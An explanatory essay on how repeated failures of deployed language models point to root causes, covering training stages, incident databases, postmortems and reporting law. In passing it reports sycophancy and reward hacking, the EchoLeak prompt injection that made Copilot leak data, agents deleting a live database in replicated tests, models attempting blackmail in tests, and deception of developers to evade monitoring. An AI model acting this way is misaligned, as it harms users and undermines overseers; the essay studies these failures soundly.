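# What repeated failures of deployed language models show about their root causes

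## How a deployed language model is built, and where a failure can enter

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of writing which fragments of text tend to follow which, then produces text one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. The companies that train and offer them (vendors) often release new versions, and all of them have had models behave in unintended ways. Some of these failures happen once, but others appear in several vendors' models or return in a later version of the same model, and that repetition is a clue to their cause.

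If one company's chatbot starts praising plainly bad business plans in March and a rival's chatbot does the same in April, the two failures may share a cause. Both models may have learned from the same web pages. Both companies may have hired the same firm to rate answers, or found separately that people press the thumbs-up button when a chatbot agrees with them. The similarity may also be a coincidence, with a careless instruction causing one failure and a training fault causing the other. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model is built and deployed.

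### From raw text to the user

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers gather text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts the next fragment of text. They do this by lowering the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the next fragment and p is the probability the model gave it. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a legal brief but has no consistent way of answering questions. The formula doesn't measure whether text is true, so the model learns a widespread falsehood as readily as a fact. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also lists poisoned text, private information and gaps in coverage among the faults that can enter here. Only the vendor has the collected text, and there is too much of it for anyone to read through. Outsiders can at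 most test the base model, if the vendor has released it.

All later training is called fine-tuning, and it usually begins with example answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days, people write some of these examples and existing models write others. A fault can enter through the human writers' habits or through errors that the new model copies from an older one. The vendor and any contractor who supplied the examples can inspect them, but the public rarely can.

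Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which at OpenAI include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest case, the total score is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. Adding a signal then reduces the relative influence of the old ones even if their own weights stay the same, and OpenAI believes that an effect like this contributed to the problems with the update it withdrew. A signal can also measure the wrong thing, and the model may then learn to get high scores in ways the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Only the vendor knows which signals it used and how it weighted them.

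A chatbot's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, because vendors often repeat these later steps on the same model. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one update, and adjustments that seemed harmless on their own can cause problems together.

The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its input can change. Before the user's message, the vendor or a developer building on the vendor's model places a system prompt, which gives standing instructions in ordinary language about role and tone. According to Ezell and colleagues, a system prompt can go wrong by saying too little about the model's role or by encouraging something nobody wanted. The system prompt is also the quickest part to change. OpenAI edited its system prompt on the night it concluded that its update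 was a mistake, whereas restoring the earlier model took about 24 hours. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own chatbot, but many operators keep theirs private.

Ordinary product code, often called scaffolding, surrounds the model. It assembles the input, fetches documents and passes commands to tools such as a browser or a database. This code can give the model the wrong document, or more access than the task needs. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 production incidents by the part that failed. Only 31 were failures in text generation, while 38 were in retrieval, 29 in tools, 28 in orchestration (the code that decides which component runs next) and 24 in the connections between components. The sample included only systems with at least two AI components, so we can infer little from the split about a plain chatbot. The product's developers are best placed to see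 such faults, and they often work for a different company from the one that trained the model.

Serving is the hardware and software that run the trained model and return its answers. A bug or wrong setting here can cause bad answers even if the model was trained well. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) divided 156 high-severity serving incidents into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the program that executes the model) and operations. Operators have the error codes and logs, but users see only slow, missing or strange answers and cannot tell whether the fault is in serving or in the model itself.

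The last step is the decision to release. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the candidate model, checks it for safety, and then tries it on a small number of users. A fault can get through at this stage if a test is missing or managers overrule a warning, though the checks themselves don't add any behaviour to the model. Outsiders learn of a missing test or an overruled warning only if the company describes it.

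No one has information about the whole sequence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that signs of an incident can be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of downstream applications. The vendor still has by far the most information, since it can hold the change logs, the training records and, for its own products, the conversations. Everyone else has to infer the cause from the model's behaviour, which is the main reason repeated failures matter so much as evidence.

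### Failures, incidents and their causes

A failure is behaviour that the vendor or developer did not intend and would want to correct, whether or not it harmed anyone. An incident is a particular event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm or clearly unintended behaviour. Public collections of incident records define incidents differently. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports submitted by volunteers, also accepts near misses.

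The trigger and root cause of a failure are easy to confuse. The trigger is the last change or input that set the failure off. A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and would keep it from recurring, and a failure may have several. A postmortem is a written account of what went wrong, why, and what the company changed. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem* describes a search service for Shakespeare's works that goes down after a new sonnet is discovered. The trigger was a sudden rush of traffic. The root causes were that load combined with a defect in the code that leaked resources whenever a search found nothing. The leak had gone unnoticed while failed searches were rare. A language model can likewise have a weakness that goes unnoticed for months until a new system prompt exposes it.

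Google's engineers record the trigger and the root cause of every outage separately. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Releasing a new program or configuration triggered 68% of the outages, while the root cause was software in 41% and a failure in the development process in another 20%. Finding what changed last is usually easier than finding the root cause, but addressing only that change often leaves the defect in place.

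Engineers also disagree about how far back to trace a failure to find its root cause. In NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), for example, a blown fuse puts out the lights. The fuse is the proximate cause, a short circuit is the intermediate cause, and the root cause is a maintenance budget too small to keep the wiring in order. NASA's analysts keep asking why until they reach an organisational factor, run out of data or arrive at something NASA cannot correct. By that standard, an analysis would rarely stop at "software", Google's largest category.

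The chatbot that praises bad business plans has the same kind of causal chain. Suppose its vendor fears losing users to a rival. Managers ask for a more pleasing product, the training team adds a reward signal based on thumbs-up clicks, and the model learns to flatter. Removing the signal would have prevented the failure, and removing the pressure quite possibly would have too. Deployment pressure (commercial reasons to release, or to keep a product fast and pleasing) can cause a failure only through something closer to the model, such as a training choice, a line in the system prompt or a shortened test. The reward signal and the competition can therefore both explain the same failure. The signal's role is easier to check, because an engineer can retrain the model without it, while nobody can repeat the product's development without the competition.

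### Three kinds of recurrence

Recurrence means that the same type of failure appears again, and it can do so in three ways that point to different places.

A failure can recur across vendors, as in the business-plan case. This draws attention to whatever the companies have in common. It can recur across versions of one model, which suggests something that the vendor carries over from one round of training to the next, such as its data or its reward signals. Or it can recur after a fix. Then the vendor has, in effect, run an experiment: it removed what it took to be the cause, and the failure returned. (How much weight each pattern deserves is a longer matter, since coincidence and uneven reporting can produce all of them.)

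Counting repeated failures requires a definition of "the same failure", and software security offers a strict one. *X.js* (2026), a study of flaws in packages for the Node.js programming platform, counts a new advisory as a recurrence if it concerns the same package and the same class of flaw as an earlier one, in a version released after a patch that demonstrably blocked the earlier attack. The bug may be in different code. By this definition, recurrences rose from 14% of advisories in 2025 to 45% in 2026, but one package, the AI agent OpenClaw, accounted for about 40% of the 2026 cases. A language model's failure can recur in the same sense, as when a vendor trains the model not to give one flattering reply and users find that another phrasing brings the flattery back.

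*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that incident records file events with the same causative factors and similar harms as "variants" of the earliest such incident, because a text generator can produce thousands of them. This keeps the record tidy, but the person filing must already know the cause, which is usually still in question for language models. Sidhu and colleagues still list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

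### What vendors share

Rival vendors have much in common. They train models of the same basic design (the transformer) on overlapping parts of the public web, and fine-tune them with similar methods. The contractors who write example answers and rate outputs may work for several vendors at once. Vendors also train models on other models' outputs, deliberately when they use another model to write examples, and accidentally because the web now contains so much machine-written text. They compete in the same markets and serve many of the same people, who like agreeable answers.

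The companies do not share the exact mixture and filtering of their data, the reward signals and weightings, the system prompts, most of the product code, or the internal reviews before release. Serving is partly shared, since each company runs its own software but several rent machines from the same cloud providers.

There is fairly good evidence that what models have in common shows up in their behaviour. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Being from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. A model from Google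 and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. A similar objection has weakened a better-known result. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to models from many vendors and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that two answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, with a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs in the original data still scored above 0.8 two to three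 times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the convergence is probably real but much smaller than it first looked.

None of these studies identifies which shared ingredient is responsible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It offered overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible reasons but did not test between them. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by machine-written text, but say the exact causes remain unclear because vendors do not disclose how they train their models.

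### Failures in tests and failures in use

Researchers can also gather evidence about causes without waiting for incidents. They can test several vendors' released models in the same situation, repeating it many times and changing one element at a time. Because researchers design these situations, often to provoke the failure, the failure rate in a test is not the rate in customers' ordinary use.

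Totals that mix the two kinds of evidence are hard to interpret. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records involving AI agents, which are models that act through tools, labelled by whether they involved real harm. Real harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and in 179 of the 202 that came from attacks in the field and spontaneous failures. The overall harm rate of 38% mostly reflects how many records of each kind the registry contains.

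Tests are strongest where they include a matched control. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline in two copies that differ only in the suspected hazard H. They then measured the difference in the probability of harm h,

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of merely observing it. One report concerned a coding agent that had deleted a company's live database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions in which the project's software tests used the live data, and in none of the 15 sessions in which those tests used a temporary copy. Over all the rebuilt incidents, five models from four vendors caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present and in at most 1% without it.

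This is good evidence that the hazard can produce the harm. It is weaker evidence about what happened in the original incidents, because the researchers could not see the companies' logs, ran current models, and had to fill in unreported details, such as the system prompt, with neutral defaults. It also doesn't explain why models from four separate companies are prone to the same mistakes. The hazard was in the environment, so removing it doesn't show which stage of training left the models prone to them.

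## What incident repositories and postmortems record, and what they leave out

Anyone who investigates a failure from outside the company has to rely on public repository records and whatever the company has published. Repositories exist mainly to document harm, while a company writing a postmortem also has a reputation to protect. Both kinds of account can be good evidence about causes, but how good depends on why and how they were written.

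### How an event becomes a record

A record in the AI Incident Database begins with a submitted document, usually a news article. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to settle before they open a new incident: whether a specific event happened, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors judge causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. One adequate source is enough, and the editors record allegations without ruling on them.

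The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the deployer, the system and the people harmed. Under the guide, editors should leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish. The rule is sensible, but it means they can record a cause only if a journalist, a court or the company has already found it.

The OECD's monitor runs almost without human editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes their most common label. Another model writes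 the title, summary and labels from three of the articles when the event enters the monitor, so the summary will normally omit a cause that the company discovers a month later. The OECD does not verify what the articles report.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from the public. Its entries have a narrative summary, links to sources, and fields for the technology and its purpose, the developer and deployer, the ethical issues, the harms and the response. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Repository, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds labels for cause, type of risk and severity of harm, along with a level of confidence. The tracker therefore also lacks any incident that the database's editors miss.

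The collections differ greatly in size. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, imported 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. All three keep growing, but it is hard to say how fast. The OECD says in one place that its monitor records about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records about 30. The OECD's larger total probably owes more to automation and a wider definition than to a better view of what goes wrong inside AI products.

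### What the definitions let in

As of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The repositories differ most over events in which nobody was harmed. Suppose a fraudster uses a cloned voice to deceive someone, but a bank employee steps in before any money is transferred. Editors at the AI Incident Database would record this as an incident. It would also be an incident under AIAAIC's definition, which covers a public event that "causes or potentially causes harm". The OECD would classify it as a hazard.

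The AI Incident Database counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Its editors count a near miss when a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. By the same logic, the database would normally exclude a harmful answer caught by a chatbot's built-in filter, even though the underlying model failed.

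Security research can also fall outside the definition of an incident. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without the user doing anything. They named the weakness EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it. Under the AI Incident Database's current rules, such a demonstration is an "issue" rather than an incident unless an attacker exploits the weakness or nearly does. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced that category in 2022, after reports of risks without events had piled up in the review queue for two years. The OECD would presumably call EchoLeak a hazard.

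The database's editors normally leave out some events that matter a great deal for the study of root causes. These include model errors that stay inside a test, invented citations that a lawyer catches in a private draft, and outages or degraded performance without serious consequences. Controlled tests provide some of the best causal evidence, and serving faults often show up as degraded performance, so both will be scarce in the database however common they are. A low count of serving faults would therefore not show that they rarely matter, because it would reflect the editors' rules for what to include.

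### Labels for causes

Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to label the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it misbehave. The annotator also marks each label "known" or "potential" to show how firmly the evidence supports it. The distinction matters because news stories about a chatbot's offensive remarks seldom describe how the company trained it.

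Ezell and colleagues give the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups. Annotators attributed this to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. They may well be right, but the label could cover either a skew in the pretraining text or, say, poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers, and these need different fixes. Labels can also hide differences between incidents that a fuller account would reveal. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents with the same model of self-driving vehicle, one in which it braked unexpectedly and another in which it misread a stop sign. An annotator could assign both the same harm and the same technical cause.

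The MIT causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused an event, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Nearly every unintended failure of a deployed chatbot would get the same three labels, whether it came from the pretraining data, a reward signal or a bug in serving. The taxonomy is useful for separating accidents from misuse, but it can't help identify which of these sources caused a failure.

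Few records carry a specific technical cause. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. The work on labeling harms is better staffed but has also covered only part of it. Two annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) label each incident independently, and others then review the result. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 incidents had such labels. The labels that the OECD lists for its monitor include harm type, severity, country and affected groups, but no technical cause. AIAAIC's main fields do not include one either.

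Language models could fill in the missing labels with little effort. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius, who had models infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees (diagrams of the conditions that could combine to produce a failure). This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it cannot recover facts about training that the reports omit, and a column of inferred causes could easily look more informative than it is.

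### What the large studies counted

The largest of the recent studies, by Popchanovska and colleagues, covers responses to incidents, not their causes. They took one news article for each of their 9,705 entries and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract what companies, courts and others reportedly did afterwards. The model extracted at least one response from 6,902 articles, then gave each record up to five labels from a list of 32. The final table contains 6,893 records.

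Two people independently labelled 300 of the records as a check. On average across the categories, their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. This statistic corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model agreed with each person more closely (0.84 and 0.88) than they agreed with each other. Everyone worked from category names without the full definitions, however, so the result shows that people and the model read the names similarly, not that they applied the definitions correctly.

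"Incident investigation" was the most common label in all three repositories, appearing in 43% of the classified records from the AI Incident Database, 33% from AIAAIC and 30% from the OECD. The label does not show that anyone found a cause, because it also covers announcements that an investigation would take place, and the study did not check whether one did or what it found. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in only 3% to 4% of records. The true figure is likely to be higher, because a company's silence rarely leads to an article.

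Microsoft engineers had much better access for *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, the study of 156 severe serving incidents. They could use internal postmortems, logs and dashboards for every such incident on their platform from April to June 2025. They attributed 60% to the inference engine, 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. About 40% of the inference engine incidents were timeouts. Five engineers shared the labelling, and a second round on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

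These numbers are strong evidence on a narrow question. When an incident had several contributing causes, the engineers recorded whichever one came first in the incident summary. This makes the labelling consistent, but the order of causes in a summary is a poor guide to which mattered most. In 48% of cases the team took no action beyond monitoring, usually because the problem was transient or resolved itself. The underlying condition may well have remained in some of these cases. Because most of the incidents involved server errors and timeouts, the study has little bearing on why a model flatters or deceives.

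*Compound AI System Reliability* studied 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from companies the study does not name. Two researchers coded each incident and sorted the results into 23 types of failure. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling differences, which is a more lenient test than measuring agreement before any discussion.

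It found that in 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every automated health check. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job switched the model that indexed documents without changing the matching model that processed questions. The system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

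The study included only incidents with a documented root cause analysis. This makes the causes it reports more trustworthy but their proportions less so, because the sample excludes failures that nobody managed to explain. The study also cites an analysis of 705 user-reported failures with DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, 45.7% of which came from the environment or infrastructure. People can download these models and run them on their own machines, so one would expect many problems with those machines.

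The most common category in each of these studies is one its sources were well placed to report. Journalists hear about investigations and lawsuits, teams that serve models see timeouts, and developers of retrieval software see retrieval faults. Combining the percentages into a general account of why language models fail would be a mistake.

### Postmortems as evidence

Vendors publish few postmortems about their models' behaviour. Among the best known are OpenAI's accounts of the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Open-source developers disclose more, since they often discuss faults in public anyway. Cloud operators write many postmortems but keep most of them internal. The Microsoft engineers, for example, could release only anonymised totals because of confidentiality agreements.

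The same engineers looked for six things in each incident: the root cause, the steps that restored service, why monitoring missed the problem, what delayed the repair, what could be automated, and what the team learned. A postmortem about a model's behaviour should also identify the exact model version, list recent changes to the training data, feedback, training methods and surrounding code, and give the evidence that connects the suspected change to the behaviour. That evidence is much stronger if the behaviour stopped when the company undid the change than if it merely began shortly after the change. It also helps if the company names the explanations it considered and rejected.

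A company might stop at a convenient cause for several reasons. A faulty line in a system prompt is easy to explain and quick to remove, while a fault in the reward signals may require retraining and explaining methods that the company regards as trade secrets. A cause that implicates management could be used in court. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages full reporting, and that nobody outside checks companies' internal analyses. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on a theory of crisis communication in which organisations under pressure deny responsibility, play it down, or apologise and compensate. The theory counts scapegoating as a form of denial, and a statement that blames one employee or supplier can help a company deny responsibility even if its facts are correct.

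Companies often publish postmortems within days, when they may not yet know the cause, so a vague or incomplete account isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. OpenAI wrote only that its combined changes "may have played a part" in the model's flattery, and that hedge seems appropriate. Anthropic later revised its first account of the 2026 incidents in which its agents acted against real systems. A postmortem is best read as the company's leading hypothesis at the time and compared with later versions and outside tests.

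Many failures never get a postmortem. Some go unnoticed, even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Other failures disappear when the vendor retrains the model for the next release, and the explanation stays in internal documents. Near misses are especially easy to lose because the AI industry, unlike other high-risk industries, has no widely used system for collecting them. The public record is therefore tilted towards public, embarrassing failures that the company could explain.

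### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating incidents that involve AI agents, and much of it also applies to chatbots. The framework, adapted from methods for analysing human error in fields such as aviation, sorts contributing causes into three groups.

System factors are features of the product that stay the same between uses: the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool that is broken or has too much access, or a web page that contains malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in how the agent handled the task, which Ezell and colleagues divide into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. For example, a coding agent asked to add payments to a website might overlook an existing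 part of the code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose an insecure way to collect card details, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to label patterns in behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

These groups form a causal chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. A report that ends with "the model misunderstood the request" records only the cognitive error. It leaves out why this model was prone to the misunderstanding and whether other models would be.

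Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak. Based on public information, the malicious email was a contextual factor, and the failure of Copilot's software to filter it was a system factor. The model either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own or recognised them and complied anyway. Public advisories do not show which. The table lists the kinds of information that could show this, and the question each would help answer.

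| Information | Factors it bears on | Question about EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts and outside content | Contextual | Which instructions reached the model? |
| Scaffolding logs | System | Did any filter examine the email or the reply? |
| Reasoning traces (text the model writes while working out an answer) | All three | How did the model treat the hidden commands? |
| System documentation and change logs | System | What defences existed, and what did the repair change? |
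| Tool permissions, state and errors | Contextual | What data could the assistant reach? |

An investigator who wants to reproduce the failure also needs the exact model version and its settings. Investigators should read reasoning traces with some caution, because the text a model writes does not always reflect what determined its answer.

Much of this information does not last. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. There are good privacy reasons for such limits, since the logs contain personal and commercial secrets. But if a failure is discovered after two months, the conversations that would explain it may be gone.

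The framework's three groups for AI agents have no obvious place for a rushed release or a manager who overruled a warning, whereas the version used in aviation has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. An investigator could use the framework to trace a failure to a badly chosen reward signal without asking why the company chose it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies also preserve the organisational context, including who approved a change, what risks they assumed and how staff could escalate a concern. Without such records, investigators will find it hard to confirm or rule out deployment pressure as a cause in any particular case.

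### What companies must report by law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by harm that has already happened. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies must report infrastructure disruption within two days, a death within ten, and other serious incidents within fifteen.

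A company is unlikely to have finished a proper investigation when it files its first report, so the European Commission's template initially requests only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. Under the third draft of the EU's code of practice, companies with the most capable general-purpose models would also report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not said how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on.

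California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, has a different threshold. Three of its four types of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count. The developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must describe the event and explain why it qualifies, but does not have to provide a root cause analysis. New York has since adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

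The public will see little of this directly. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information but not to publish individual reports. Ezell and colleagues suggest making private investigations accountable by releasing some incident data or reporting regularly on trends.

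Legal reporting could still improve the evidence, because a regulator can compel companies to disclose information and can compare cases across them. But a chatbot's flattery or invented sources will seldom meet either law's reporting threshold, and most of the repeated failures that researchers have documented are of this less dramatic kind.

### Which failures appear, and how many times

Press coverage determines much of what the repositories contain. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations are easy to miss. A company with many products will also tend to have more incidents on record than a company with one. A count of incidents therefore does not measure relative safety, and calculating a rate would require estimating how much people used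 each product.

These biases can make a failure seem to recur. After a strange chatbot failure makes the news, journalists look for it elsewhere and users know what to post. Three similar stories about three vendors in the following month might reflect a shared root cause, but they might equally reflect closer attention to something that had been happening all along. The biases can also hide recurrence, because later cases of a familiar failure, such as invented legal citations, are less newsworthy than the first.

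The records often lack the details needed to recognise a real recurrence. To show that a failure occurs across vendors, a researcher needs to know which vendors were involved. When a lawyer does not disclose which tool wrote a false citation, the AI Incident Database's editors must not guess, however likely ChatGPT may seem. This policy is right, but it leaves a recognisable failure with no identified vendor. To show that a failure returned in a later version, the researcher needs version numbers, and many records give only a brand name. Atherton and McGregor caution that a system named in 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026, so two records that list "ChatGPT" could describe the same model or two quite different ones.

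Incident totals can also count the same failure more than once. All three of the large repositories include the case in which the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer false information about refunds. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove such duplicates, so one event can add three records to their totals. A single repository can also contain duplicates. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days, after which its software is likely to treat new coverage as a separate event. A lawsuit that follows six months later could therefore look like a second failure.

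Editors at the AI Incident Database attach later coverage of an incident to the original record. They may file a distinct event as a variant if it involved the same system and had similar causes and harms. If they do not know which system was involved, the database's guide recommends a looser link. They may open a separate incident if filing a variant would hide something important, and they can record both a whole campaign and a notable event within it. These are reasonable choices for an archive, but they make the number of records a poor measure of how often a failure occurred.

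Suppose a faulty update leads a chatbot to give a thousand people the same dangerous advice, and two of them sue, some months apart. The AI Incident Database might record this as one incident, one incident with a variant, or two incidents. The OECD's monitor might record several events. The vendor would probably publish one postmortem, if it published any. Someone looking for a root cause would count the thousand conversations as one occurrence, because they share one version and one fault. The failure would count as recurring if the advice returned after the vendor had withdrawn the update, or if a rival's chatbot began to give it too.

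## How repeated failures count as evidence for a cause

A researcher who has good evidence that the same failure has appeared in several vendors' models, or has returned in a new version, can then try to infer the cause from the pattern. Different causes tend to produce different patterns, but these patterns overlap a good deal, so repetition alone is usually consistent with several explanations.

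### What each cause predicts

The table lists what we would expect to see under each of five causes. "Fine-tuning objective" means whatever the example answers and reward signals favour. Every entry has exceptions.

| Cause | Seen across vendors | Persists across versions | Present in the base model | Vanishes without the system prompt | Returns after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Often, because vendors' text overlaps | Usually, if the vendor reuses the text | Yes | No | Often, if the fix changed only later stages |
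| Fine-tuning objective | Often, if vendors reward similar things | Until the vendor changes the objective | No, or only weakly | No | Often, if the objective stayed in place |
| System prompt | Rarely | Only while the instruction remains | No | Yes | Only if a similar instruction comes back |
| Serving fault | Rarely, unless vendors share software or a host | Not reliably, since it can come and go within one version | No, if the base model runs on other machines | No | Only if the bug comes back |
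| Deployment pressure | Often, but perhaps by different routes | Often, perhaps in a new form | Usually not | Only if the pressure acted through the prompt | Often, perhaps in a new form |

Finding the same failure in several vendors' models does little to show which of these causes produced it. Vendors train on overlapping text, fine-tune for similar goals and compete for the same customers, so shared failures would be expected from three of the five causes in the table. They are mainly evidence against the system prompt and serving as causes, because vendors mostly manage those separately.

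A failure that returns after a fix helps identify the cause only if the fix is known. If the vendor rewrote its system prompt and the failure came back, the prompt was probably not the root cause. If the vendor removed a reward signal and retrained the model, the failure's return is evidence that the signal was not the cause. When a vendor announces "improvements" without describing them, outsiders can infer very little about the cause from the failure's return.

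Testing the base model, or the finished model without its system prompt, is more useful because each test removes a possible cause of the failure. The base model lacks everything that fine-tuning added, while removing the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Outsiders can often run the test without a system prompt because, as Ezell and colleagues note, there may be none when a developer connects to a model directly.

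Testing the base model and removing the system prompt can both give misleading results. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so a weakness may stay hidden until the tester finds the right wording. A failure that disappears when the system prompt is removed may still depend on a weakness in the weights that another prompt would expose.

Deployment pressure is the hardest cause to test because it acts only through one of the other causes. Almost any pattern of failures is compatible with it, so evidence for it has to come mostly from company records.

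### Agreement and difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described two methods for finding causes in his System of Logic of 1843. In the method of agreement, an investigator gathers cases in which an effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they share. In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case in which the effect occurs with a case in which it doesn't, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance. That circumstance is the cause, or a necessary part of it.

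Inferring a common cause from failures that recur across vendors is a use of Mill's method of agreement, in which one looks for a circumstance shared by every case. The method works well only if the cases share a single circumstance, and rival vendors' models share many. Mill also recognised that one effect can have different causes on different occasions, in which case a shared circumstance may be irrelevant. Looking for models that have the suspected cause but do not fail is a partial remedy. If a company trains on the same web text and its chatbot does not flatter users, that text can't be enough to cause flattery. Incident repositories are little help here because they record only failures.

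A vendor applies the method of difference when it retrains a model without one reward signal and keeps everything else the same, which engineers call an ablation. Much of our understanding of the best-understood failures, including some models' frequent mentions of goblins and the blackmail that models attempted in tests, comes from interventions of this general kind. Comparing two successive releases is a weaker version of the method, because a release usually changes several things at once.

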